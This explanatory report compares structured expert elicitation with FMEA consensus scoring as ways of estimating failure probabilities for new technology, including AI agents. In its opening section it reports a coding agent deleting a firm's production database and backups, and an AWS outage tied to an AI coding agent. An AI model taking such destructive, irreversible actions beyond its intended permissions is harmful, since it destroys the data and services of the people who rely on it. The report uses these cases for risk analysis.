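# Structured expert elicitation and consensus scoring for estimating the probability of new technology failures

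## Failure probabilities when there is no failure record

Structured expert elicitation and consensus scoring are two ways of judging how likely a technology is to fail when it is too new to have a failure record. In structured expert elicitation, several experts give numerical probabilities under a fixed procedure, and an analyst combines them. In consensus scoring, a team discusses each possible failure and agrees on one rating for it. Engineers and risk analysts have used both for decades on machinery such as rockets and reactors. Researchers now propose them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

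Suppose a company is about to give a new AI agent access to its live systems. An agent is a program, built on an AI model, that can edit files, run commands and call outside services for its user. The company wants to know the chance that the agent will cause a serious outage in its first year. The agent has never been used, so the analyst can't divide its past failures by its past uses and has to use the records of other agents instead.

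Some of that record is clear. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies, in nine seconds with a single call to its cloud provider. Other cases are harder to count. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises Financial Times reporting that an Amazon Web Services disruption in December 2025 lasted 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, namely misconfigured access controls, that the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that a second outage in the same reporting never happened. The OECD's incident database entry, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026),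 nevertheless lists at least two outages and classes them as an AI incident. An analyst could therefore count zero, one or two failures depending on which account they believe, and the count also depends on how they define "serious".

The number of uses is even harder to establish, since firms have little reason to announce that an agent ran for a year without trouble. Even with perfect counts, the analyst would have to choose between the outage rates for all agents, for agents built on the same model, and for agents with restricted permissions, and each group will have its own rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* illustrates it with a man's chance of living to 80, which changes depending on whether one counts him among males, non-smokers or philosophy professors.

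### Frequency and degree of belief

"Probability" has two meanings, which is part of the difficulty. One is frequency, the number of failures divided by the number of uses. If probability were only frequency, a coin that is never tossed would have no probability of landing heads, and a coin tossed once would have a probability of either 0 or 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The same problem applies to the agent's first year, which happens only once. The mathematician Richard von Mises accepted this consequence and held that the probability of one particular person's death has no meaning. His view is consistent, but it does not help the company, which will act on some estimate of the probability whether it deploys the agent or holds it back.

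*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gave the two ideas separate names. It used "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials, including imagined ones, and "probability" for a numerical measure of someone's state of knowledge. It defined the probability scale using a basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is defined as the confidence a person has that a blind draw will give a coupon numbered 632 or lower. An expert who puts the chance of an outage at 2% is therefore as confident of the outage as of drawing one of 20 marked coupons from the basket. Under an older definition based on bets, the same expert would consider two cents a fair price to buy or sell a ticket that pays one dollar if the outage happens.

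An expert can also be unsure about the rate itself. Engineers distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which is randomness in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge that more data can reduce. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) shows how the two combine in a structure that fails when the load on it exceeds its strength. Strength has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and load has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. If both follow a normal distribution, the failure probability is 0.0027. That figure assumes that the engineer knows the means and deviations exactly. If the mean strength is 45 instead, the same formula gives about 0.010, and if it is 55, about 0.0006. Being unsure of the mean strength by 10% in either direction therefore spreads the failure probability over a factor of about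 17.

This kind of doubt about the agent matters once more than one company uses it. Suppose an expert thinks the agent's design is equally likely to be sound, with one outage per 1,000 company-years, or flawed, with one per 50. For a single company, the probability of an outage in the first year is the average, 1.05%. If 100 companies deploy the agent and their outages are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one outage that year is 9.5% if the design is sound and 87% if it is flawed, or about 48% overall. If the expert knew the rate was exactly 1.05%, the chance would be 65%. Kaplan and Garrick's remedy was to state a probability distribution over the frequency, because the single-case probability can be calculated from the distribution but not the other way around.

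Most of the uncertainty about AI is epistemic. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) trace it to missing historical data, outside researchers' lack of access to the models, and the way developers make them. Training fits billions of internal values to data, so nobody has a blueprint for predicting how the system will behave.

### Kinds of novelty

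"New" covers situations that leave an analyst with very different amounts to go on.

The mildest case is a new part in a known system, such as a new valve in an established pump design. Engineers know how the pump fails and have failure rates for its other parts, so experts have to estimate only the valve's failure rate, and bench tests can help.

A known system in a new setting is harder to assess because its old failure rates may no longer hold. DNV GL's *Qualification of New Technology* (2012) is a recommended practice for equipment whose failure endangers life, property or the environment. It treats proven technology in a new environment as new technology, and does the same for a novel assembly of individually proven components. Havtil's *§ 14a Qualification and use of new technology and new methods*, part of Norway's offshore safety rules, similarly covers both new products and known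 products used in a new way.

The PocketOS deletion fits this description fairly well. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes tooling that developers regard as standard. The agent found an access token that was meant for a limited function but carried broad permissions. The cloud provider's interface did not require confirmation, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the data. An estimate that considered only the agent, and not the permissions and backups, would have missed most of what made the failure serious.

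Some systems have ways of failing that are not yet known. Any list of their possible failures is incomplete, so even careful estimates for every item on it can miss the failure that happens. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, calls this completeness uncertainty and distinguishes it from uncertainty about a risk model's input values and about the model's form. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a large 1975 American analysis of nuclear accidents, had worried about scenarios its analysts had not thought of.

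Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding a category called "other" to the list of scenarios and giving it a probability like any other entry. They noted that there is always some evidence about this probability, because no scenario in the category has yet occurred. If one had, it would be on the list by name. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then shows how far the trouble-free years should lower the estimate. This works reasonably well for an industry with a long operating history. An agent in its first year has no trouble-free years, so the estimate for "other" will be close to whatever the analyst believed at the start. Including the category is still useful because the total then contains an explicit allowance for unlisted scenarios.

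### The two families of method

The best-known form of consensus scoring is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team lists the ways a system can fail and rates each one. With a facilitator, the members agree on ratings, usually from 1 to 10, for how severe the failure would be, how likely it is (the occurrence rating) and how hard it would be to detect. The product of the three ratings is the risk priority number (RPN), and the team deals with the highest numbers first. The RPN ranks failures for action but is not a probability, so an RPN of 200 cannot be compared with a limit of one failure in 10,000 years. Multiplying the ratings also loses information. Kaplan and Garrick objected even to the simpler formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance.

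Structured expert elicitation estimates the probability directly. The analyst defines the event precisely enough that anyone could later tell whether it happened, then asks several experts separately for estimates and ranges around them. In many versions, the experts see or discuss each other's answers and may revise them. The Delphi method does this anonymously and in rounds. A formula or a final agreement among the experts then combines the answers into one distribution. A decision-maker can compare the result with a limit, and Touzet and colleagues sketch a regime for AI in which regulators check developers' risk estimates against thresholds fixed in advance. An analyst can also use the number in a larger calculation, such as the chance that an agent makes a destructive error and the backups fail as well. The number may look more precise than it is, and Touzet and colleagues warn that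 people give too much weight to numbers that look exact.

A team can first use FMEA to find the few failures that matter most, then use elicitation only for those, because it takes more effort per question.

### How to check a probability judgment

An expert's probabilities can obey the laws of probability and still be inaccurate. An expert who gives a 90% chance of an outage and a 10% chance of no outage is consistent, as is one who says 1% and 99%. The analyst has to compare experts' probabilities with what actually happens to tell who judges well.

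Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated expert gives a 10% probability to each of 200 events, about 20 of them should occur. No single outcome can show that a 10% forecast was wrong, so calibration is a property of a set of forecasts.

A common overall measure is the Brier score. For each forecast, take the difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not; square it; and average over all *N* forecasts:

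$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A Brier score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. For example, two forecasters, A and B, might each estimate the probability of an outage for the same ten new agents, two of which later cause one.

| Agents | Outcome | A's forecast | B's forecast | A's squared error, each | B's squared error, each |
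|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | outage | 20% | 70% | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| 1 | no outage | 20% | 70% | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| 7 | no outage | 20% | 5% | 0.04 | 0.0025 |

A's score is 0.16 and B's is about 0.07. A is perfectly calibrated, because A said 20% all ten times and two outages occurred. But identical forecasts don't help in choosing between agents, whereas B flagged three agents as worth worrying about and was wrong about only one. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell agents apart. It also rewards honesty, because a forecaster who believes the probability is *q* but reports *p* has an expected score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

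Comparing forecasts with outcomes can barely distinguish between experts when failures are rare. Suppose one expert puts an agent's chance of failing within a year at 1 in 1,000, another puts it at 1 in 10,000, and 20 agents run for a year without a failure. The experts' Brier scores are 0.000001 and 0.00000001, both nearly perfect. The first estimate implied a 98.0% chance of no failures and the second a 99.8% chance, so the result favours the second by a factor of only 1.02. About 3,000 agents would have to run for a year without a failure to favour the lower estimate by 15 to 1.

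A failure among the 20 would also leave the question largely open. It would favour the expert who said 1 in 1,000 by roughly ten to one, but it would surprise both experts, and a forecast of 1 in 20 would fit the result far better than either of theirs. The limits that matter for dangerous technology often fall in this range, where a tenfold error is important and a small sample cannot reveal it.

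Analysts therefore often test the experts instead of the estimate. They add calibration questions from the experts' own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, reviewed 33 applications of one such method between 2006 and March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. That is a strong reason not to take a specialist's number on trust. It is more debatable how much a good test result proves, because experts who do well on questions with known answers may not do well on a question without one, especially when the system's ways of failing are unknown.

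### Standards of comparison

A fair comparison of the two families has to consider repeatability, accuracy, informativeness and the resources each requires. Repeatability is the extent to which a second team, or the same team some months later, would reach the same result from the same information. A repeatable method can still be wrong, but if two competent teams give very different answers, at least one of them is wrong. Accuracy is agreement with what happens, and for probabilities the main test of it is calibration. Informativeness is how narrow an expert's stated ranges are compared with a vague background distribution. It matters because an expert who gives an enormous range for every question will rarely miss, but the answers will rarely be useful. The resources required are mainly the time of people who are scarce and busy.

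Whether an estimate is good enough depends on what the company or regulator has to decide. Kaplan and Garrick insisted that a risk can be judged acceptable or unacceptable only alongside the costs and benefits of the alternatives. A team with money to repair five of 50 weaknesses needs a reliable ranking but can do without probabilities. A regulator with a limit of 1 in 1,000 needs a number, and couldn't decide from a range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The same range would be enough if the limit were 1 in 20.

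## How an FMEA team agrees on a score

FMEA gives a team a procedure for ranking a system's weaknesses when the company can afford to repair only a few of them. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, traces the method to an American military standard from 1949 and credits Ford with bringing it to the car industry in the 1970s. Carmakers now require their suppliers to use it, and carmakers' trade bodies publish the charts that teams use to assign ratings. A design FMEA examines a product before its release, and a process FMEA examines how a factory makes it.

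### One failure from map to repair

The team can be small. *Failure Effects and Resolution of Modes* (Selvan, Jegadheesan and colleagues, 2013) describes a brainstorming session at an Indian foundry in which a production manager, a mould engineer and a quality engineer, led by the quality assurance manager, rated three mould designs for a valve. Omnex's *System FMEA / DFMEA / DVP&R* (2019), a training course for car suppliers, recommends a wider group that includes test and component engineers, a scribe, and a facilitator who knows the method well.

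In a 2020 *Quality Digest* article, the engineer William Levinson takes one failure through a process FMEA. He took the case from a book by the Japanese engineer Shigeo Shingo and rated it using his own judgment, but a team would go through the same steps.

The process uses a drill press to make four reference holes in a flange, the flat rim by which one part bolts to another. The team starts by mapping the steps. A worker places the flange in a jig so that it touches three reference surfaces, the press drills the holes, and the worker takes the part out. For each step, the team writes down the intended result, and the failure mode is the opposite. In the first step, the failure mode is that the flange does not touch all three surfaces. The effect is misplaced holes and a useless flange. The cause may be a lapse by the worker or a jig that lets the flange slip.

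The team gives each cause its own line and occurrence rating. Accendo Reliability's *The Scale from Remote to Certain* explains why with the example of a cable that can break because its wiring corrodes or because the wiring is too thin and cracks from fatigue. The two causes need different repairs, and engineers could not tell from a single rating for "cable breaks" which repair to make first.

The team then rates the line for severity, occurrence and detection, with 10 as the worst score on each scale. The occurrence rating accounts for the factory's existing measures to prevent the cause, and a 10 for detection means nothing would catch the problem. Levinson gave the misplaced flange a severity of 7, because some of the output would be scrapped, and bad parts might stop a customer's assembly line. He gave it an occurrence of 8, because only the worker's attention prevented the error, and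 a detection of 8, because only human inspection would find it. The RPN is 7 × 8 × 8, or 448.

A team should act on an RPN that high. The factory in Shingo's account ran electric wires to the three surfaces so that the drill would not start unless the flange touched all of them. The wiring cost about $25 in 1980s money. Levinson lowered the detection rating to 2, which reduced the RPN to 112. In a real FMEA, the team also records the person responsible and a deadline on the form, and Omnex tells teams to keep the action open until someone has verified that it works.

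### Settling disagreements

Engineers on the same team often rate the same FMEA line differently. Omnex tells the team to set severity by consensus, and advises it to note whether an occurrence rating comes from consensus, records of similar designs or a statistical study. This advice doesn't cover how to reach consensus.

One of the more specific rating guides divides each scale into named bands, such as "low" for 2 to 3 and "moderate" for 4 to 6. If two members' ratings fall in neighbouring bands, the team averages them. If there is a whole band between them, the team must keep talking until every member can accept one rating, even if some don't fully agree with it. The team can't use an average or a majority vote in that case, so a single member can block a rating. Whenever a value falls between two ratings, the team enters the higher one.

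These rules are quick to apply, and the second one protects a lone dissenter who knows something the others don't. The rules also remove the disagreement from the record. If the form shows a 4, a reader can't tell whether all five members said 4 or their scores ranged from 2 to 6. How much that matters depends on what the ratings stand for.

### What one point is worth

The traditional occurrence scale assigns a failure rate to each rating. The version below comes from Selvan and colleagues, except for the last column, which gives the ratio between each rate and the next one down.

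| Rating | Description | Failure rate | Multiple of the rate one rating lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Very high: failure almost inevitable | more than 1 in 2 | at least 1.5 |
| 9 | Very high | 1 in 3 | 2.7 |
| 8 | High: repeated failures | 1 in 8 | 2.5 |
| 7 | High | 1 in 20 | 4 |
| 6 | Moderate: occasional failures | 1 in 80 | 5 |
| 5 | Moderate | 1 in 400 | 5 |
| 4 | Moderate | 1 in 2,000 | 7.5 |
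| 3 | Low: relatively few failures | 1 in 15,000 | 10 |
| 2 | Low | 1 in 150,000 | at least 10 |
| 1 | Remote: failure unlikely | less than 1 in 1,500,000 | |

Each one-point increase on the occurrence scale multiplies the failure rate by about 1.5 at the top of the scale and by 10 near the bottom. Suppose a failure has a severity of 8 and a detection rating of 5, and two engineers disagree about whether its occurrence is 3 or 4. Changing the rating from 3 to 4 raises the RPN by a third, from 120 to 160, but the failure rate increases by a factor of 7.5, from 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 2,000. Changing it from 9 to 10 also adds 40 points to the RPN, but the failure rate increases by a factor of only 1.5, from 1 in 3 to 1 in 2.

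Under the guide's rules, the two engineers would need little discussion because their ratings are in neighbouring bands. The ratings average 3.5, which the team rounds up to 4.

In the guide's own, more extreme example of averaging, one member says 2, another says 6, and the team enters 4. On the occurrence scale, the members' ratings stand for rates of 1 in 150,000 and 1 in 80, which are 1,875 times apart. If both are equally credible, the average of the two probabilities is about 1 in 160. A rating of 4 stands for 1 in 2,000, which is more than 12 times lower. Averaging ratings on this scale therefore pulls the result well towards the more optimistic member, even though rounding up looks cautious.

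The failure rate that a rating stands for also varies from chart to chart. On one scale for vehicle designs, a 3 means 1 failure in 2,000 vehicles and a 10 means 1 in 10 or worse. To convert a team's rating back into a failure rate, a reader has to know which chart the team used. Omnex warns against comparing two teams' ratings at all, even for products that appear identical, because the ratings are subjective and each team works in its own circumstances.

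### Bowles's objections to the RPN

Bowles's *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* (2005), the best-known critique of the arithmetic, calls the RPN easy to apply but seriously flawed. Shebl, Franklin and Barber explain his points with numbers in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (2012).

His basic objection is that the ratings are ordinal, meaning they rank failures without measuring how far apart they are. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying such ratings gives a product with no definite meaning.

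The other problems come from multiplying the ratings. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can be an RPN. No multiple of 11 can occur, for example, and the largest value below 1,000 is 900. The possible values are also concentrated at the low end. Selvan and colleagues count 67 at 200 or less and only three above 800, so a gap of 100 points means different things in different parts of the scale.

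Very different failures can have the same risk priority number (RPN). Twenty-four combinations of ratings give an RPN of 120. In *Quality Digest*, Levinson compares two failures with an RPN of 240. In one, severity is 10, occurrence 8 and detection 3, and the few defects that escape can kill a customer. In the other, severity is 3, occurrence 8 and detection 10, and many defects escape but cause only a minor annoyance.

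How much a one-point disagreement changes the RPN also depends on the other two ratings. A failure rated 3 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 8 for detection has an RPN of 192, and so does one rated 8, 3 and 8. Adding one point of severity raises the first RPN by 64 and the second by 24.

The traditional charts add to the problem because their scales increase in different ways. In Selvan and colleagues' chart, each point of detection adds roughly 10 percentage points to the chance that a defect reaches the customer, while each point of occurrence multiplies the failure rate. For example, a failure with a severity of 8, an occurrence of 6 and a detection of 5 has the same RPN, 240, as one with a severity of 8, an occurrence of 3 and a detection of 10. But if we use the midpoints of the detection ranges, defects from the first failure reach customers about 80 times as often as defects from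 the second.

The RPN can still separate the worst failures from the trivial ones, since a failure with three high ratings will score above one with three low ratings. Problems arise in the middle of the list and at any fixed cut-off. AIAG, the American car industry's standards body, said in its 2008 manual that an RPN threshold was not an acceptable way to decide whether a failure needs action, but Barsalou notes that some customers still impose one on their suppliers.

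### Action priority

AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint FMEA handbook in 2019. According to VDA QMC's *FMEA Alignment VDA and AIAG* (2018), the main reason was that suppliers to both countries' carmakers had to assess their products differently for each, because the rating tables did not match. The two bodies also dropped the RPN in the new handbook.

The handbook replaces the RPN with a table that assigns an action priority of High, Medium or Low to each of the 1,000 combinations of ratings. Severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection. For a High, the team must either find an improvement or explain in writing why the present controls are adequate. It should do the same for a Medium and may do so for a Low. SAE International's 2021 revision of its FMEA standard lets teams use either the RPN or action priority.

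| Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 | High |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 120 | Medium |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 120 | Low |
| 8 | 4 | 5 | 160 | Medium |
| 9 | 3 | 5 | 135 | Medium |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | 180 | High |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 | Low |

The first three rows show the main improvement: failures with the same RPN now get different priorities, and the dangerous one comes first. The table also removes the need to multiply ordinal numbers, because a committee of engineers judged the combinations directly. When severity is 8 and detection is 5, the team no longer has to settle whether occurrence is 3 or 4, since the priority is Medium either way.

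If severity is 9, however, the same one-point dispute determines whether the result is Medium or High. Any table of categories has boundaries, and near a boundary a single point can still change the result. In the last row, a failure that could kill someone and that no test would reveal gets a Low if the team rates its occurrence at 1, meaning that the design makes the cause impossible. Low is the right result if the team is correct, but it depends entirely on that one rating.

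The priorities are also coarse. Barsalou generated 10,000 combinations of ratings by computer, using every rating equally often, and found that 32% were High. The share will differ in practice because real teams use some ratings more than others, but a long FMEA could easily have dozens of Highs, and the table doesn't rank them. In the same simulation, a company using an RPN cut-off of 100 instead would have passed over 249 of the 3,199 High combinations and acted on 625 of the 4,725 Low ones.

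The drilled flange shows the effect of the new weighting. According to Shingo, mounting errors disappeared after the factory fitted the wires. The RPN fell by three quarters, but the action priority stayed High because the wires stop the drill without making the worker any more likely to place the flange correctly. Levinson defends this result because someone still has to keep repositioning flanges. Only a device that pushed them into place would bring the priority down to Low, in Levinson's view, though a manager with other problems to fix might reasonably disagree with the High rating.

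VDA QMC states that the three action priority levels rank the need for action and do not measure risk. They therefore address Bowles's criticism about how to order repairs, but they do not help a team estimate the probability of failure.

### How the scale rates new technology

The 2019 handbook also removed failure rates from the main occurrence charts. With the older charts, Levinson writes in *Quality Digest*, a team could take the failure rate from a study of how consistently the process performed, but without such a study it might have to guess. A team rating a design now considers how familiar the design is and how well the prevention controls work. A nearly identical, mature design with long use in the field gets a 2. A new design based on similar technology gets a 7, and a technical innovation the company is using for the first time gets an 8 or 9.

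In the draft that the two bodies circulated for comment, a team was to enter a 10 when occurrence "cannot be determined at this time", when there were no preventive controls, or when occurrence was extremely high. A reader therefore couldn't tell from a 10 alone whether the team thought failure was very likely or didn't know how likely it was.

The published handbook omits the draft's phrase "cannot be determined". The chart that Omnex reproduces labels a 10 "Extremely High" and describes it as the first application of a new technology anywhere, without operating experience or under uncontrolled conditions, and without testing. A team that does not know the failure rate of something wholly new will still enter a 10. The draft's wording was more candid, because the form now records the team's ignorance as a prediction of extremely frequent failure.

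Giving a new technology an occurrence rating of 10 is a sensible rule for deciding what to work on. Any failure with a severity of 7 or more and an occurrence of 10 gets a High priority, however good the tests are at detecting it, so nobody can approve a new technology without scrutiny on the grounds that it has never failed. But the rating can't be read as a probability. An AI agent in its first year would get a 10 whether its chance of causing a serious outage was 1 in 2 or 1 in 2,000, and an analyst who looked up that 10 in the traditional chart would report a chance of more than 1 in 2. Omnex cautions that an occurrence rating "may not reflect the actual likelihood of occurrence".

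The rule has a second drawback. If most of a system is new, most of its failure causes will start with an occurrence score of 10. The team can then rank those causes only by severity and detection, just when it most wants to know which failures are likely.

Testing can lower the rating. The handbook originally allowed this only for ratings of 7 to 10, but the corrections of June 2020, in the Japanese Standards Association's *AIAG & VDA FMEA ハンドブック 初版 正誤票* (2020), extended it to all ratings. They also deleted an optional chart that tied occurrence ratings to predicted failures over time. A new design that has successfully completed its test procedure can qualify for a 3. In the traditional chart, a 3 means 1 in 15,000, and it takes about 45,000 independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that. The new chart's description of a 3 doesn't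 specify a number of trials, so a drop from 10 to 3 shows that the team has done its testing but gives little information about how rare the failure has become.

### The case for FMEA

This would not much trouble many of the method's users, because they value FMEA mainly for the discussion. AIAG's 2008 manual, which Omnex quotes, says that much of the benefit comes from what a team learns by talking the system through, and that this is reason enough to use the method. A design engineer may know that a seal is weak, and a test engineer may know that no planned test would reveal it, but the danger becomes clear only when they share what they know in a meeting. Even Shebl and colleagues, who reject the RPN's arithmetic, found FMEA useful for helping hospital staff from different professions map and understand how they give a drug.

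The completed form also records what the team learned. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) recommends baseline FMEAs, which carry lessons from earlier developments into each new project, so the next team doesn't have to start from scratch. It also argues that consistent use of FMEA reduces the cost of later changes. In the drill press example, the weakness is hard to overlook once an engineer has written "worker's attention" in the column for prevention controls, and the $25 repair would have been worth making whether the occurrence rating was 7, 8 or 9.

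This defence is strong for failures on the team's list, since a team can find and fix a failure without knowing its probability. But the method's conventions keep some failures off the list. Omnex teaches that causes should be realistic and that teams do not consider extreme events. Teams also assume that each cause is enough on its own to produce the failure. The PocketOS deletion had several causes acting together, and an FMEA would put those on separate lines. For failures that need several things to go wrong together, engineers use fault tree analysis, which works backwards from the accident through the combinations of events that could cause it. To calculate the accident's probability, they need a probability for each event in the tree, which an occurrence rating does not provide.

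## How repeatable and accurate FMEA scores are

A simple test of repeatability is to give two FMEA teams the same system and compare their forms. Most of the researchers who have tried this, or who have checked a form against later events, work in hospitals. Hospitals adopted FMEA from industry in the 1990s, and they keep error records that researchers can compare with a team's list.

### Two teams and one drug process

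Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, had two teams at two London hospitals separately analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics that can damage a patient's kidneys or hearing if too much is given. The conditions favoured agreement because the hospitals belonged to the same NHS trust and followed the same antibiotic guidelines, and the same two facilitators ran the meetings and fixed the first and last steps of the process. Each team had seven members, met four times for 90 minutes and settled its scores by consensus.

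The teams drew similar maps of the process but found different failures in it. Each team listed 50 failures, and only 17 were on both lists. The second team gave 16 of those 17 a higher RPN than the first team did. Its RPNs for the 17 shared failures add up to 4,518, compared with 1,165 for the first team.

| Shared failure | First team's RPN | Second team's RPN |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient gets the drug | 12 | 168 |
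| Staff fill in the wrong laboratory form | 16 | 160 |
| Patient has no cannula for the drip | 16 | 240 |
| Doctor prescribes the wrong dose | 80 | 160 |
| Nobody writes the prescription | 96 | 80 |
| Nurse gives the dose at the wrong time | 100 | 576 |
| Doctor does not see the blood results | 168 | 280 |

The two teams also ranked the failures differently, which matters more than one team being stricter because the hospital would fix the highest-ranked failures first. The rank correlation between the teams' RPNs for the 17 shared failures is only about 0.4, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The top five failures on the first team's full list concerned prescribing and monitoring. Three of the second team's top five concerned giving the drug, and the other two were different monitoring failures. The top fives had no failures in common, so a hospital with money for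 five repairs would have chosen five different ones depending on which team it asked.

The teams came closer to agreeing on occurrence, the rating most like a probability. Their severity and detection scores for the shared failures differed significantly, while the difference in occurrence fell just short of significance (p = 0.069). This is weak evidence of agreement, because the sample was only 17 failures and the test compares each team's overall spread of scores, so it can miss disagreements that cancel out. Both teams gave use of the wrong laboratory form an occurrence of 8, so the tenfold gap in its RPN came entirely from severity and detection. But for staff who can't interpret the blood results, one team gave an occurrence of 3 and the other an 8. On their scale, an 8 meant about once a month and a 5 about once every six months. A 3 is rarer still, so the two ratings differ by more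 than a factor of six.

The teams also had different mixes of professions. The first included two microbiologists and a laboratory manager, and the second had four pharmacists. Two teams are too few to show how much of the gap came from their professions and how much would have appeared between any two teams.

### Which ratings people disagree about

A study of a new cancer treatment gives better evidence on whether profession affects scores. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, Koh, Tan and colleagues (2025) assessed a technique that fires a proton beam only while a marker implanted in the patient is in the planned position. Their centre in Singapore had treated 15 patients with it. Three physicists rated 96 possible failures, and three radiation therapists, who operate the machine, rated 47 of those failures. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient,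 for which 1 is complete agreement.

For the treatment stage, the physicists' agreement was 0.80 on occurrence and 0.89 on detection, but it fell to 0.46 and 0.30 when the therapists' ratings were included. The physicists presumably had similar training and saw the same parts of the work, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed of how often the failures would happen. A team drawn from one department could easily mistake this kind of agreement for evidence that its scores are accurate.

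*Application of an updated severity-based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario scored 63 possible failures in a typical course of radiotherapy. They scored alone, discussed the widest disagreements and could then revise their scores, but they did not have to reach a consensus. Here too, detection was harder to agree on than severity or occurrence. Some of the remaining disagreement probably reflected real differences between the centres, which use different equipment and software. In an earlier round, scores had moved closer together when the group rewrote vague entries as concrete scenarios, so some of the physicists had been rating different events under the same name.

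How the nine sets of scores were combined had a large effect. With average scores, the action priority table rated 8 of the 63 failures Medium and none High. With the highest score anyone gave on each scale, it rated 38 Medium or High. Rangel and colleagues judge action priority less sensitive to scoring differences than the RPN, which is hard to reconcile with a jump from 8 to 38. Their RPN method selected 24 failures with average scores and 30 with the highest ones, but it would be steadier in any case because it always takes the top quarter of the list.

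Fixed cut-offs are just as sensitive to differences between raters. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, another radiotherapy study, one rater's highest RPN was 90 and another's was 420. *A technology-specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* further examined any failure with an RPN of 100 or more. Under that rule, none of the first rater's failures would have been examined further.

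### What the meeting contributes

Scorers can disagree widely before they reach a consensus score. At a British lung radiotherapy centre, described in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff scored 34 failures separately before they met. For 17 of the failures, the scores on at least one scale were more than five points apart. The team then talked and agreed on a single number for each. In the surface-guided study, two physicists scored separately, and the team settled the differences by discussion but did not record them.

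It isn't clear that group discussion improves scores more than mathematically combining individual rankings does. Guerrero and Bradley (2013), in *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, compared failure rankings made by individuals, by groups that reached consensus, and by a calculation that combined individual rankings without discussion. The groups ranked failures better than the individuals did, and the calculation did as well as the groups.

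Averaging the raters' individual scores should work well because unrelated errors tend to cancel. If five raters are each typically off by 2 points for unrelated reasons, their average will typically be off by only about 0.9. If half of the variance in their errors comes from a belief they all share, the average will still be off by about 1.5. A discussion could correct a shared mistake if one member knew better and persuaded the rest, but Guerrero and Bradley found no sign that consensus helped on balance.

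Their experiment was about ranking failures, but a team also has to find them. At the British meeting, the team removed two failures from the list and added four, which averaging scores could not have done. Discussion also helped the Ontario physicists discover that they had read the same entry differently. So the meeting is probably best used to write and clarify the list, with members scoring it separately afterwards.

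That division of labour would also save time. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, quotes a review of hospital FMEAs in which the average analysis took eight people eight meetings of an hour and a half, or 96 hours of staff time. If a calculated average ranks failures as well as a consensus does, it is hard to justify spending hours negotiating whether a score should be 5 or 6.

### Occurrence ratings against counted errors

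Even if teams agreed, their ratings could be wrong. Checking them requires knowing how often a failure really happens, including when nobody notices. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* (Kim, Juneja and Viscariello, 2024) estimates that frequency from errors that staff look for twice.

At their radiotherapy clinic in New Jersey, a physicist checks each treatment plan before treatment starts and again in the first week. Suppose each check catches the same share *E* of the errors that reach it. If *N*₀ errors occur, the first check catches *N*₁ = *E N*₀ and the second catches *N*₂ = *E*(*N*₀ − *N*₁). Solving the two equations gives

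$$E = 1 - \frac{N_2}{N_1}, \qquad N_0 = \frac{N_1^2}{N_1 - N_2}$$

In 2,358 plans, a first check found eight dose calculation errors and a second check found two more. If both checks were equally effective, each caught about 75% of the errors that reached it, and about one error slipped past both. The total would then be about 11 errors, or 0.5% of plans. A published consensus from an American task group of medical physicists, which pooled judgments from many institutions, implied about 0.15%.

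Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. A rate of 0.15% would produce about 3.5 errors in 2,358 plans, and the probability of ten or more would be about 1 in 300. But the consensus was meant for clinics in general, and this clinic may make more of these errors than most, or record more of them, since it had a dedicated log and its staff were told to record everything. A published rating can therefore be wrong by a factor of three for a particular user and still be right for the average clinic. A factor of three is also a fairly small error for an estimate made without counting.

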